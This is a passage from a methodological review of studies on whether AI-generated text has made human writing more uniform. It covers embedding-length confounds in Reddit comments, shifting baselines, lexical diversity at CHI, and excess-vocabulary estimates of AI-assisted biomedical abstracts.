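Liu and Shu showed that most of this pattern came from comment length. They used DeBERTa, the encoder from the original analysis, to compare the same 20,000 comments cut to 10 words and to 150 words. The mean cosine similarity was 0.064 higher at 150 words, a difference eight times the reported jump.

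DeBERTa produces a vector for every token, and the original analysis averaged these vectors to get one embedding per comment. All these embeddings share a large common component. Averaging over more tokens cancels out more of what is particular to a comment, so the embeddings of long comments are closer to the common component and to one another.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that the main cause is changes of meaning within a text, more than length itself. For a text whose embedding is the average of k sentence embeddings, they prove that

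C_mean = 1 − √[1 − ((k − 1)/k) · C_pair]

C_pair is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between pairs of sentences in a text. C_mean is the average distance from each sentence to the text's embedding. For ten sentences, a C_pair of 0.4 gives a C_mean of 0.2. If the sentences keep to one subject and C_pair is only 0.1, C_mean is about 0.05. The embedding therefore loses more of the particular content of a long text that changes subject than of one that doesn't.

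### The placebo and the simulation

Liu and Shu next used a placebo test to find out how much of the result could come from comment length alone. They replaced each comment with a random one of similar length, drawn from any group and any month. The new series kept the original pattern of lengths but lost any connection with politics, subject, author or date. They repeated this fifty times.

In the real data, similarity among conservatives jumped by 0.0089 more than among progressives (p = 0.021). In the placebo data, the difference averaged 0.0072, which is 81 per cent as large, and was significant in 58 per cent of the repetitions. The real and placebo series for conservatives had a correlation of 0.97.

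Short comments from 2019 might differ in content from short comments from 2024, so Liu and Shu ran a simulation with fixed content. They built every artificial month from the same pool of 8,000 long comments, cutting them to the lengths that people had written in that month. The simulation produced a difference of 0.0069, or 78 per cent of the real one.

In a simpler version of the simulation, one group's comments shrank by 30 per cent over the first two years and then stayed the same length, while the other group's never changed. The simulation included no change in December 2022, but the analysis still found a significant difference at that date in 55 per cent of runs with DeBERTa, 70 per cent with BGE, an encoder trained to judge similarity, and 10 per cent with mpnet, another encoder of that kind. Even when neither group's comments changed in length, 10 to 15 per cent of runs gave a significant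 result, rather than the expected 5 per cent. A p-value of 0.02 from this design is therefore weak evidence even when the measure is sound.

### Comparing comments of similar length

To remove the effect of length, Liu and Shu divided the comments into five bands, with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words. They calculated the mean cosine within each band, then averaged the five results with equal weight. Under DeBERTa, random pairs of comments with fewer than 15 words had a mean cosine of 0.879, and pairs of comments with more than 120 words had a mean of 0.970. Averaging those two figures with equal weight gives 0.925, regardless of how many comments of each length people write in a given month.

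With DeBERTa, this correction reduced the difference between the two camps from 3.96 standard deviations (p = 0.021) to 1.09 (p = 0.26). With mpnet and all six million comments, the difference was 0.00.

The corrected result is better evidence against a large convergence among conservatives than against a difference between the camps. Liu calculates that the test for conservatives alone had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a jump of 0.49 standard deviations, about half the effect first reported. The comparison between camps would have had the same chance only if the difference were 3.5 standard deviations. The estimate of that difference also depends on whether the camps are assumed to have had separate earlier trends (0.04 standard deviations) or a shared one (−2.61).

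### When the baseline begins

The baseline's starting date also mattered. The uncorrected difference between the camps was significant with a baseline starting in 2019 but not with one starting in 2021, which left out most of the decline in the length of conservatives' comments.

A later start does not always make an effect smaller. The table gives Liu's corrected estimates of the jump in December 2022, in units of each series' standard deviation before that date.

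| Group | Baseline from 2019 | Baseline from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| r/AskConservatives, right-leaning | 0.13 (p = 0.45) | 0.61 (p = 0.011) |
| r/AskConservatives, left-leaning | 0.36 (p = 0.012) | 0.85 (p = 0.002) |
| r/AskALiberal, right-leaning | 0.04 (p = 0.82) | 0.26 (p = 0.43) |
| r/AskALiberal, left-leaning | −0.23 (p = 0.52) | −0.21 (p = 0.71) |

With the later baseline, both groups in r/AskConservatives appear to converge, the left-leaning one more so. A researcher who used only that baseline could report convergence after ChatGPT, though with no clear link to ideology. After Liu corrected for making eight estimates, only the left-leaning group's jump from the 2021 baseline remained significant.

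Liu recommends reporting both baselines because neither is clearly right. The forums were small and changing quickly in 2019, but a baseline that starts in 2021 provides only 23 months of data from which to project a trend across the next three years.

As another check, Liu treated every date from April 2019 to October 2025 as if ChatGPT had been released then. If the release had driven the camps apart, the jump at the actual release date should have been larger than at almost any other date. It ranked only at the 60th percentile for the difference between the camps, and at the 64th for conservatives alone.

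### What did change in the forums

The two camps came to write more like each other, but this happened before ChatGPT. Liu measured the squared distance between their average embeddings within each length band. By 2022 the distance had fallen from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in r/AskConservatives, and from 0.0080 to 0.0025 in r/AskALiberal. It then stayed flat in r/AskConservatives and rose slightly in r/AskALiberal. A placebo that kept only the comments' lengths gave distances below 0.001, so length cannot explain the fall. Liu did not test what caused it.

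A frozen reference could easily mislead here. A researcher who compared r/AskConservatives in 2025 with the same forum in 2019, without data from the years between, would find that the distance between left and right had shrunk by almost 90 per cent. This change was complete before ChatGPT appeared, but the researcher might well attribute it to chatbots. With 2022 as the reference, the researcher would find no convergence.

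Liu also checked whether individuals had drifted towards a common way of writing. For each month, Liu compared each author's average embedding with everyone else's in the group. If chatbots were making people write in a shared style, each author should have become more typical after 2022. Authors became slightly less typical in three of the four groups, and there was no significant change in the fourth.

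The forums' membership changed much more. In r/AskConservatives, people who first posted after November 2022 wrote 73 per cent of each group's later comments. In three of the four groups, newcomers' comments were slightly more alike than those of established users in the same month. An updated reference from such a forum therefore reflects changes in both who writes and how they write.

### Stack Exchange and other studies

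Length followed the opposite trend on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but produced a similar false result. Liu and Shu analysed 575,000 answers posted on eight of its sites between January 2018 and March 2024. On Super User and Unix & Linux, the two largest technical sites in the sample, similarity measured with DeBERTa jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release. The placebo jumped more, by 1.90 standard deviations on Super User and 2.09 on Unix & Linux.

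The average answer grew from 103 to 109 words on one of the two sites and from 95 to 110 on the other. Reddit comments became shorter and then stopped shrinking. Both changes looked like convergence.

To see how many other results might have this problem, Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that measured convergence or diversity with embeddings. They rated 6 of the 12 studies that compared texts from different periods as at medium or higher risk, and 4 of the 19 that compared texts from the same period. They could not confirm that any of the 12 had adjusted its similarity scores for length. The ratings are their own judgement of each study's design, and a study at risk may still have reached the right conclusion.

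Only one of the 12 had centred its embeddings by subtracting their overall average. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared programs that people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science site, from 2019 to mid-2026. The code became more alike in its literal wording, but Burtch found no evidence that the contestants' approaches had converged.

Centring embeddings and rescaling them to length 1 can hide a real convergence or even make it look like divergence, as happened with Doshi and Hauser's stories. Suppose two AI-assisted stories lie 0.1 from the overall average, on opposite sides of it, while two unaided stories lie 0.5 from it, in directions 60 degrees apart. The assisted stories are only 0.2 apart, and the unaided ones are 0.5 apart. After centring and rescaling, the assisted pair has a cosine of −1 and the unaided pair 0.5, so the assisted stories appear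 far more different from each other than the unaided ones do.

Liu and Shu avoided this by measuring each story's squared distance from the average of the other stories in its group, without rescaling. Centring does not change that distance. By this measure, the assisted stories were more alike by 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations, depending on the encoder. If Burtch rescaled the centred embeddings, it would be worth measuring the Kaggle programs the same way.

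### Do these objections apply to the Internet Archive study?

The objection to DeBERTa does not apply to the encoder Dolezal and colleagues used, which was trained to judge the similarity of sentences. They did not centre the embeddings either, but ordinary pages had a mean cosine of only 0.0526, so no large common component dominates the scores.

Length could still matter. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, trained an encoder from the same MiniLM family on short questions. It gave "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" a cosine similarity of 0.06. When they repeated each question 100 times, the similarity rose to 0.42, although the meaning had not changed. Dolezal and colleagues' encoder was trained differently, so any effect may differ in size. But even the scores from mpnet, the encoder least sensitive to length in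 Liu and Shu's truncation test, varied between 0.125 and 0.151. That range of 0.026 is larger than the 0.0175 gap between AI pages and other pages.

Taking the longest paragraph from each page reduces the problem. The 100-word minimum removes very short texts, and by Gao and colleagues' argument, a paragraph on one subject should lose less of its meaning in the averaging than a whole page would. But length still varies, because the longest of twenty paragraphs will tend to be longer than the longest of five. If pages grew over the period, the samples probably did too. AI paragraphs may also differ in length from human ones. The placebo test would settle this without new embeddings, by swapping each paragraph for one of the same length from a random month.

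The objection about the baseline is stronger here than for Reddit, because Dolezal and colleagues have only four months of data from before ChatGPT, while Liu had 47. That is too few to compare two starting dates or try earlier cut-offs, but they could test whether the AI score predicts similarity better than the passage of time. Liu ran such a test on an index that rose with each major model release. The index appeared to predict similarity among conservatives, but 22 per cent of 1,000 indices that rose on random dates fitted at least as well.

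Shared news is a smaller concern. In the Reddit forums, similarity between comments in different threads rose around major political events and returned to normal by the sixth week. The Internet Archive samples contain one page from each of thousands of hosts, so a single event should affect them less.

### Similarity on Wikipedia since 2013

A study with a much longer baseline reports that convergence began well before chatbots. Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, measured the mean cosine of English Wikipedia pages in Common Crawl for each year from 2013 to 2025. They fitted this curve to the results:

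similarity = 0.35 + 0.0935 · (1 − e^(−0.1029 · (year − 2013)))

The fitted curve for similarity on Wikipedia rises from 0.350 in 2013 to 0.406 in 2022 and 0.416 in 2025. The rise is 0.066 from a 2013 baseline but only 0.010 from a 2022 baseline. About 85 per cent of the rise since 2013 came before ChatGPT could have had any effect. If new web pages followed a similar trend, similarity and AI text would have risen together in the Internet Archive samples whether or not one caused the other.

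Satharasi and Iyengar attribute the early rise to older neural networks that websites used for translation, summarisation and tidying text. They did not test this explanation, and the dates fit it poorly. More than a third of the fitted rise had occurred by 2016, the year Google Translate began using neural networks.

Length could also explain the rise in similarity. The study reports no control for it, and its encoder is a larger version of the BGE model in Liu and Shu's truncation test. With the smaller model, mean cosine similarity rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150, more than twice the whole rise on Wikipedia. However, length had almost no effect on BGE's results for Stack Exchange answers, so its effect on encyclopedia articles is uncertain. Comparing pages of similar length would show how much of the rise remains.

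The choice of pages may matter too. Satharasi and Iyengar used whatever Wikipedia pages each year's crawl contained, and they acknowledge that the number varied. If later crawls held more articles of one type, such as short biographies, similarity would rise even if the writing had not changed. Following the same articles through dated versions would remove this effect. If similarity still rose, comparing translated articles with others would directly test the claim about older tools.

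The fitted curve cannot help detect an effect of ChatGPT, because its formula makes each year's rise smaller than the last. Satharasi and Iyengar also use it to predict that models will begin to deteriorate from training on AI text by 2035, when similarity reaches "90% saturation". This level, 90 per cent of the way from the curve's starting point to its ceiling, is a mean cosine of 0.434, only 0.018 above the fitted value for 2025. The study gives no evidence that models would fail at that level.

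## Forty-four years of CHI papers: a venue compared with its own past

Conference proceedings give a longer and steadier record than web crawls, because every paper has a publication year and its text doesn't change after publication. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) studies the proceedings of CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. Its corpus contains 14,262 papers, with 115.5 million words, from all 44 proceedings between 1982 and 2026.

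The study compared the 4,009 CHI papers from 2024–2026 with the 2,262 from 2021–2023. CHI 2024 was the first edition whose authors could have used ChatGPT to write their papers, because they submitted them in September 2023.

### Past changes as a yardstick

With thousands of papers, almost any difference between two periods is statistically significant. Kosch and colleagues therefore asked whether the latest change was large compared with earlier changes at CHI. They measured 37 past shifts by comparing earlier three-year periods with the three years before them, then ranked the latest shift against these. A change no larger than ordinary drift should rank somewhere in the middle.

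They measured each shift with Cliff's delta, the chance that a random later paper scores higher than a random earlier one, minus the chance that it scores lower. For MTLD, the latest delta was 0.46, so the later paper had the more varied vocabulary in about 73 per cent of pairs.

Ranking the shifts requires no assumption about the shape of the earlier trend, whereas an interrupted time-series analysis, which Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) applied to preprints in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, usually does. But the 37 past shifts overlap, since the years from 1982 to 2023 have room for only seven separate six-year comparisons, so ranking first among 38 shifts is less remarkable than it sounds. The small early proceedings, such as the 29 papers of 1985, create a bias in the other direction, because small samples produce large shifts by chance and so make the early shifts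 harder to exceed.

Twelve of the 14 measures moved further than ever before. The table shows four of them and the two exceptions.

| Measure | 2021–2023 | 2024–2026 | Size compared with past shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTLD | 91.4 | 108.6 | Largest |
| Yule's K | 95.9 | 83.7 | Largest |
| Words of seven or more characters (%) | 33.1 | 37.0 | Largest |
| Flesch reading ease | 29.4 | 22.3 | Largest |
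| Hedges such as "may", per 10,000 words | 95.9 | 97.8 | 24th percentile |
| Variation in sentence length | 0.54 | 0.54 | 3rd percentile |

Yule's K is roughly 10,000 times the chance that two words drawn at random from a text are the same, so a lower K means a more varied vocabulary. K fell by 12.7 per cent and MTLD rose by 18.9 per cent. A lower reading-ease score means harder text.

Vocabulary had been growing more varied for decades before chatbots. The median MTLD rose from 64.8 in 1982 to 93.6 in 2020, or about 0.76 points a year. Between the two recent periods, whose midpoints are three years apart, it rose by 17.2 points, compared with the 2.3 expected at that pace.

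Kosch and colleagues calculated these MTLD scores from the first 1,500 words of each paper, to remove the effect of length. That opening makes up 41 per cent of a typical paper from 1982–1995 but only 15.5 per cent of one from 2018–2026. Early scores therefore cover more of the methods and results than recent scores, which mostly cover introductions. This difference may explain some of the long rise, but it cannot explain the recent jump, because MTLD rose by almost as much, 17.7 per cent, when they used the full text.

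### How the reference year reverses a result

If a model wrote the openings of CHI papers with an MTLD of 95, it could look more or less varied than people, depending on which year's papers it was compared with.

| Reference | Human MTLD | Measured narrowing (points) | The model's vocabulary looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 64.8 | −30.2 | 47% more varied |
| 1995 | 81.3 | −13.7 | 17% more varied |
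| 2010 | 85.5 | −9.5 | 11% more varied |
| 2021–2023 | 91.4 | −3.6 | 4% more varied |
| 2024–2026 | 108.6 | 13.6 | 13% less varied |
| 2026 only | 128.9 | 33.9 | 26% less varied |

A researcher could reasonably use papers from either 2021–2023 or 2024–2026 as the reference for recent human writing. They would conclude that the model's writing is more varied than people's if they chose the earlier papers, and less varied if they chose the later ones. Which conclusion is correct depends on why the papers' scores rose.

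### Did the change begin before chatbots?

Kosch and colleagues estimated when each measure changed direction by fitting two straight lines to its yearly medians and choosing the best-fitting break. The breaks for word choice and vocabulary fell between 2021 and 2023. The 2021 papers were submitted in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models sped up a change that had already begun.

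This is convincing for long words and difficult prose. Reading ease fell from 32.3 in 2020 to 28.3 in 2023, then to 18.6 in 2026. It is much less convincing for vocabulary, since the median MTLD fell slightly from 93.6 in 2020 to 91.8 in 2023, then rose to 128.9 in 2026. An estimated break can come slightly too early because the second line may start from the last year at the old level. If scores stayed at 92 up to 2023 and then rose to 104, 116 and 128, a line starting in 2023 would fit as well as one starting in 2024.

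The submission date may also be the wrong cut-off, because some CHI 2023 papers could contain AI edits if authors revised them after ChatGPT's release. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026), a study of language technology papers, uses the deadline for final versions instead.

Miletić and Falk point out that Grammarly, which corrects grammar and suggests small changes of style, was already available before then. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well a classifier could identify scientists' native languages from their English. The classifier's accuracy dropped most around 2016, when neural machine translation spread, and the drop after chatbots appeared was not statistically significant. Papers from before 2022 may therefore already show the effects of older tools.

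In 2021, CHI also replaced its page limit with a word limit, and papers grew longer. Kosch and colleagues sorted the papers from 2021–2026 into four groups by length and found that average word length rose by 0.25 to 0.29 characters in every group. Paper length alone therefore does not explain the longer words, but the researchers could not rule out some other effect of the new rule.

The conference also grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, which brought in many new authors. Kosch and colleagues did not follow the same people over time, so they could not separate changes in authors' habits from changes in who the authors were. They argue that earlier turnover never produced shifts of this size. CHI's earlier growth supports this argument. The conference more than tripled between 2005 and 2010, from 93 papers to 302, partly because it had added a track for four-page papers.

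Another possible cause is a shift in subject towards AI, which they tested using words that carry no subject matter, such as "of", "this" and "while". Given one random paper from 2021–2023 and one from 2024–2026, a classifier using only the frequencies of 157 such words ranked them correctly 86 per cent of the time. When they split the years 2011–2016 at 2014 as a check, the figure was 58 per cent, not far above chance.

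### Shared phrases and false trends

MTLD is calculated separately for each paper, so it cannot show whether papers are becoming more alike. If every author adopted the same rich vocabulary, MTLD would rise while the differences between papers shrank. Kosch and colleagues therefore also measured the share of distinct four-word sequences that appear in at least two papers. For each year, they averaged this share over 60 draws of 25 papers, using the first 2,000 words of each paper.

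The share fell from 0.61 per cent in 1982 to an average of 0.39 per cent in 2009–2020. It then rose by about a tenth, to between 0.42 and 0.45 per cent in 2021–2025, and returned to 0.39 per cent in 2026. Removing every phrase with AI vocabulary hardly affected the rise. Kosch and colleagues doubt that chatbots caused it, because it began in 2021 and disappeared in 2026, when the most authors should have been using chatbots.

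One edition's return to the old level is weak evidence against convergence. The measure also counts a phrase that appears in two papers the same as one that appears in all 25, so it could miss a few stock phrases spreading through the whole conference.

An earlier version of this series showed a decline over the last three editions because the extracted text sometimes included the standard copyright notice that the publisher, ACM, prints on the first page of papers. The notice was in the extracted text of 20 of the 25 papers drawn for 2020, but of only 6 per cent of all the 2019 papers.

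A short notice can raise this measure sharply because writers rarely use the same four-word sequences. Twenty-five papers of 2,000 words each contain about 50,000 sequences, nearly all different, so a share of 0.39 per cent means about 195 shared ones. A 100-word notice in two or more of the papers would add 97 and raise the share to 0.58 per cent. This increase of 0.19 percentage points is over four times the real rise from 2021 to 2025. Yet the notices, running headers and similar text that Kosch and colleagues removed from the whole collection made up only 1.09 per cent of its words.

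Unequal numbers of papers had produced another false decline. At first the researchers compared the same total number of words from each year. As papers grew longer, fewer were needed to reach that total, and the number compared fell from 31 in early years to 9 in recent ones. A phrase counts as shared only if it appears in more than one paper, so comparing fewer, longer papers made sharing appear to fall. Using the same number of papers from each year and the same number of words from each paper solved the problem.

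### Small steps and a large distance

Comparing each year only with the one before can hide a large change. For this test, Kosch and colleagues used Burrows's Delta, which measures how much two years differ in their use of grammatical words. They put each word's frequency on a common scale and averaged the absolute differences between the years. Since frequencies based on few papers are noisy, they used random samples of 29 papers from every year.

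The distance from 2016 to 2026 was 1.365, the largest of 34 ten-year spans and ahead of 1.124 for 1982 to 1992. Yet recent writing looked unusually stable from one year to the next. The median distance between neighbouring years was 0.87 up to 2020 and 0.76 afterwards, and the step from 2022 to 2023 was the smallest on record.

These results are compatible because most of each yearly distance does not accumulate. Ten steps of 0.76 in one direction would total 7.6, more than five times the distance CHI covered. Much of a yearly step must be sampling noise or movement that later years reverse. A small but consistent drift is hard to detect amid this variation from one year to the next, but it adds up over ten years. A researcher who updates a reference every year and finds no notable change could therefore have a badly outdated reference after a decade.

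The record for the decade depends on the 2026 papers. The other two spans that reach into the chatbot period, which end in 2024 and 2025, rank only fourth and tenth. Kosch and colleagues treat 2026 as provisional because some of its changes may come from how the publisher produced the text. For instance, long dashes became about twice as common that year, but so did the shorter dashes that authors use in number ranges. The 2026 reference in the table above needs the same caution.

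Dashes also show how scanning can alter an old reference. The long dash never appears in the extracted text of the papers from 1982–1990, because the software that read the scans often recorded it as hyphens. Compared with that text, a model would seem to overuse dashes enormously, even if they were just as common in the printed papers.

### Why did vocabulary become more varied?

If authors now use more varied wording, the 2021–2023 reference has aged, and the hypothetical model really is less varied than people writing today. If AI-edited prose caused the rise, the 2024–2026 reference is contaminated, and the older one is the better baseline. AI text would then be raising the human score and making narrowing look too large, whereas in the earlier web examples it lowered the score and hid narrowing.

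If unaided papers still scored 91.4 and AI-edited papers scored 125, a rough estimate from the formula for averages is that about half of the papers would have to be AI-edited for the combined score to reach 108.6.

Several comparisons support the idea that AI text scores higher than human text on lexical diversity. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave the same essay question to 240 people and four ChatGPT models. People used about 38 different words in every 50, GPT-3.5 used 41, and the newer o4-mini used 45. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested 18 models on emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat. In all four, every model had a higher MTLD than human texts from before ChatGPT, although the people had not been given the same tasks. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), the number of different words was 43 per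 cent of the total word count in AI-written research papers and 26 per cent in human ones. The AI papers were 17 per cent shorter, which raises their percentage, but probably by much less than the gap between the two figures.

Editing a text with a language model can affect its vocabulary differently from generating the whole text. When Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from papers published in 2022, vocabulary tended to become less varied, though not on every measure. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) compares several levels of help from newer models. Polishing an abstract with two OpenAI models left the number of different words per 100 characters almost unchanged, while rewriting one from a rough draft added 0.7 to 0.9. Abstracts that a model drafted from a title had 16.2, compared with 13.2 in human abstracts from 2019. Light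 polishing therefore probably doesn't explain the rise at CHI, but rewriting and drafting could.

Lee's Korean abstracts showed a similar pattern to the CHI papers, without CHI's growth or change of length rule. They averaged between 87 and 88 different words every year from 2018 to 2023, then reached 97.8 in 2026, while their length hardly changed. However, in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) found that opening paragraphs in *The New York Times* were about as varied in 2025 as in 2023, though they counted grammatical types of word instead of the words themselves.

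Some of the rise at CHI may come from grammar, regardless of who wrote the papers. "Of", "a", "is" and "be" became less common, which Kosch and colleagues link to compressed phrases such as "user interface adaptation" in place of "adaptation of the user interface". Using these words less often raises vocabulary scores even if authors choose their other words as before. If "of" fell from 4 to 3 per cent of all words, Yule's K would drop by 7 points, more than half the observed fall of 12.2.

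Hyphenated compounds have a similar effect. Hyphens within words became 53 per cent more common between 2020 and 2026, and Kosch and colleagues counted each compound as one word, so "AI-based", "AI-assisted" and "human-AI" are three different words. Recalculating MTLD without grammatical words, and with compounds split, would show how much of the rise remains.

### Telling the explanations apart

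Researchers could take CHI passages from before 2022, have models polish, rewrite or redraft them, and compare the scores before and after. If none of these treatments raised MTLD enough to match the change in the published papers, AI editing could not explain that change. The test should include models from each year, because Kendro and colleagues found that newer ones used more varied vocabulary.

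Following the same authors from 2021–2023 to 2024–2026 would remove the effect of newcomers. Researchers could also split the later papers by estimated AI use, as *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) did with manuscripts from three archives. If MTLD rose as much in papers with no sign of AI as in the others, the authors' own writing would probably have changed. But undetected AI text could produce the same result, and authors might have picked up new words from chatbots.

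Lee found that in Korean abstracts, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of word variety all rose by 1.0 to 1.1 different words per 100 characters. A small group of heavily rewritten abstracts could not have caused this, because the top scores should then have risen while the least varied tenth stayed about the same. Near-universal use of AI or a general change in how people write could have.

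## Scientific abstracts: projecting the pre-2022 trend forward

Researchers can estimate what people would be writing now if chatbots had never appeared, instead of comparing recent papers with older ones as the CHI study did. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, did this for individual words. They calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word, using 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research.

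The idea came from studies of excess deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic. Those studies estimate how many people would have died without the pandemic and subtract that from the actual number of deaths, without having to establish what killed each person. Similarly, Kobak and colleagues did not have to decide whether a model had written any particular abstract.

They calculated a word's expected share of abstracts in 2024 as

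q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 · max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

where p is the observed share in each year. The formula extends the rise from 2021 to 2022 for two more years. If the word became rarer between those years, the formula keeps it at its 2022 level. A word found in 10 per cent of abstracts in 2021 and 10.5 per cent in 2022 would have an expected share of 11.5 per cent in 2024. Kobak and colleagues left out 2023 because chatbots could already have affected it.

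The excess is the observed share minus the expected share. "Potential" had an excess of 5.2 percentage points in 2024. The ratio of the two shares is more informative for rare words such as "delves", which was 28 times as common as expected.

### From extra words to AI-processed abstracts

Each abstract counts only once however often it uses "potential", so if models caused the word's whole excess, they must have written or edited at least 5.2 per cent of the abstracts. Kobak and colleagues raised this lower bound by counting abstracts that contained any word from a set. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6 per cent and a set of ten common ones, including "crucial" and "notably", gave 13.4, so they settled on 13.5. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) had put the bound at 10 per cent in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, using data only up to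 June 2024.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) tightens the bound. In December 2025, 50 per cent of abstracts in PubMed Central, an archive of full papers, contained "these", compared with an expected 33 per cent. The excess of 17 points leaves out AI-processed abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. The earlier formula for averages allows for them. Since at most 100 per cent of AI-processed abstracts can contain "these", the formula gives a c of at least 0.17 / (1 − 0.33), or 25 per cent.

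Using large sets of words, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that models had helped to write 31 per cent of abstracts in 2024 and 53 per cent in 2025. They estimated that 89 per cent of full papers from December 2025 showed signs of AI help somewhere in the text. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68 per cent of those from discussion sections and 32 per cent of those from methods sections.

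With an updated reference made of these abstracts, a true gap of 20 points would measure as 9.4 points if 53% of the abstracts were AI-processed (c = 0.53) and scored the same as the model under test.

The method cannot separate direct contamination from indirect influence, because researchers who pick up words like "crucial" from chatbots also add to the excess. Kobak and colleagues expect indirect influence to be much smaller and slower than direct use, though some of the same words have become more common in speech.

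### Changes in level and slope

Hubarava and Ineichen projected the style of abstracts as well as their vocabulary. They analysed 638,937 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Of these, 403,247 were about artificial intelligence, 115,255 about statistics, 38,424 about quantitative biology and 82,011 about medicine. For each feature of the text, they fitted an interrupted time series to the monthly averages. This model, like Liu's original model of the Reddit comments, has one straight line before a break and another after it. Here the break is at November 2022. The level term is the jump at the break, and the slope term is the change in the monthly trend. If abstracts had been gaining 0.01 syllables per word each year and then began to gain 0.03, the slope would have changed by 0.02 a year.

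The table gives the change in yearly slope, divided by the standard deviation of the monthly averages before November 2022.

| Feature | AI | Quantitative biology | Statistics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllables per word | 4.15 | 3.78 | 2.75 | 1.24 |
| Flesch reading ease | −3.50 | −3.41 | −2.56 | −0.87 |
| Greatest sentence depth | −2.13 | −1.31 | −1.69 | −1.88 |
| Variation in sentence depth | −1.93 | −1.12 | −1.42 | −1.91 |

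After 2022, abstracts in all four fields moved towards longer words, lower reading ease and shallower sentences. A sentence's depth is the number of words in its longest chain in which each word depends grammatically on the one before, so a sentence with clauses inside other clauses is deep. Sentences within an abstract also became more alike in depth, relative to the earlier trend. Longer words explain most of the change in another readability score, the Flesch–Kincaid grade, with the share ranging from 54 per cent in medicine to 94 per cent in quantitative biology.

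Some of this may have begun before ChatGPT. When Hubarava and Ineichen moved the break to January of 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021, they often found changes in the same direction. The actual date gave the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was syllables per word in statistics, where a break in January 2021 gave a change of 3.20, compared with 2.75 for the actual date. If the models with earlier breaks still included the months after ChatGPT's release, the later change would have raised their figures too. Ending each of those series in October 2022 would prevent this.

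The medical baseline is the weakest. Its preprints start in June 2019, 41 months before the break, and 34 of those months fall in 2020 or later, when Covid-19 dominated medical research.

### How marker words expire

A baseline built on a few marker words does not last, as "delve" shows. Use of the word in the preprints rose sharply after ChatGPT's release and then declined. A single straight line fits such a peak badly, and Hubarava and Ineichen's estimates of the change in slope were negative and not significant. A researcher who looked only at the slope could conclude that use of the word had not changed.

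Authors may still be using models even if "delve" becomes less common, because they can delete the word from a model's draft and keep everything else. Lee cites work by Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta, who found that "delve" declined after it became widely discussed as a sign of ChatGPT, while less well-known markers kept rising. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) found that "underscore" appeared in about 3 per cent of full papers in PubMed Central in 2022 and nearly 30 per cent in 2025.

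Newer models also favour different words. In Lee's Korean abstracts, the verb for "contribute" fell from 11.9 per cent of abstracts in 2025 to 7.8 per cent in 2026, while the verb for "suggest" rose from 13.0 to 21.4 per cent. When Lee had models draft abstracts from titles, an OpenAI model from 2024 used "contribute" in 77 per cent of them, but two from 2026 used it in 5 and 6 per cent. A researcher who tracked "contribute" alone would have thought AI use was falling in 2026.

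### News in 34 languages

Marker words have also spread outside science and English, though less dramatically. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) took up to 100,000 online news sentences per language from 2020–21, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first half of each and had it write the rest. Juzek then compared these endings with the human ones to find the 20 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that the model overused most. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

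Juzek then counted each language's 20 words in real news. From 2020–21 to 2023–24 they became 15.1 per cent more common on average, with rises in 26 languages and falls in eight. Control words, which the model and people used equally often, became 4.5 per cent rarer. They partly substitute for a projection, since a change that affected all vocabulary would affect them too, but they cannot correct for an earlier trend in the marker words. In ten languages with data from 2012, some of the words Juzek tracked had been rising slowly before ChatGPT and then rose much faster.

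English rose by 25.5 per cent and Romanian by 88.9 per cent, while Korean fell by 22.2 per cent. Juzek could not rule out changes in the mix of news sites, because the collection does not record where each sentence came from. The period may also have ended too soon to show a rise in Korean, since Lee found no unusual change in Korean abstracts in 2023 and a rise only from late 2024.

The average rise depends on the word list, and was 9.9 per cent with 50 words per language instead of 20. The choice of model also matters, because GPT's ranking of overused English words correlated at 0.85 with Claude Haiku's but only 0.46 with Gemini's. A rise in marker words does not establish that news has become less varied, and Juzek does not conclude that it has.

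### How far a trend line can reach

A projection becomes less certain with every year it is extended. Suppose people's diversity score varies around a straight trend with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a researcher fits a line to n years, the standard error of the prediction for year x is

√[1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

where xᵢ are the years used and x̄ is their average. The last term grows with the distance from the middle of the fitting window. The table gives the standard error in points for three windows.

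| Predicted year | Line fitted to 2021–2022 | Line fitted to 2018–2022 | Line fitted to 2003–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 2026 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 2030 | 12.1 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

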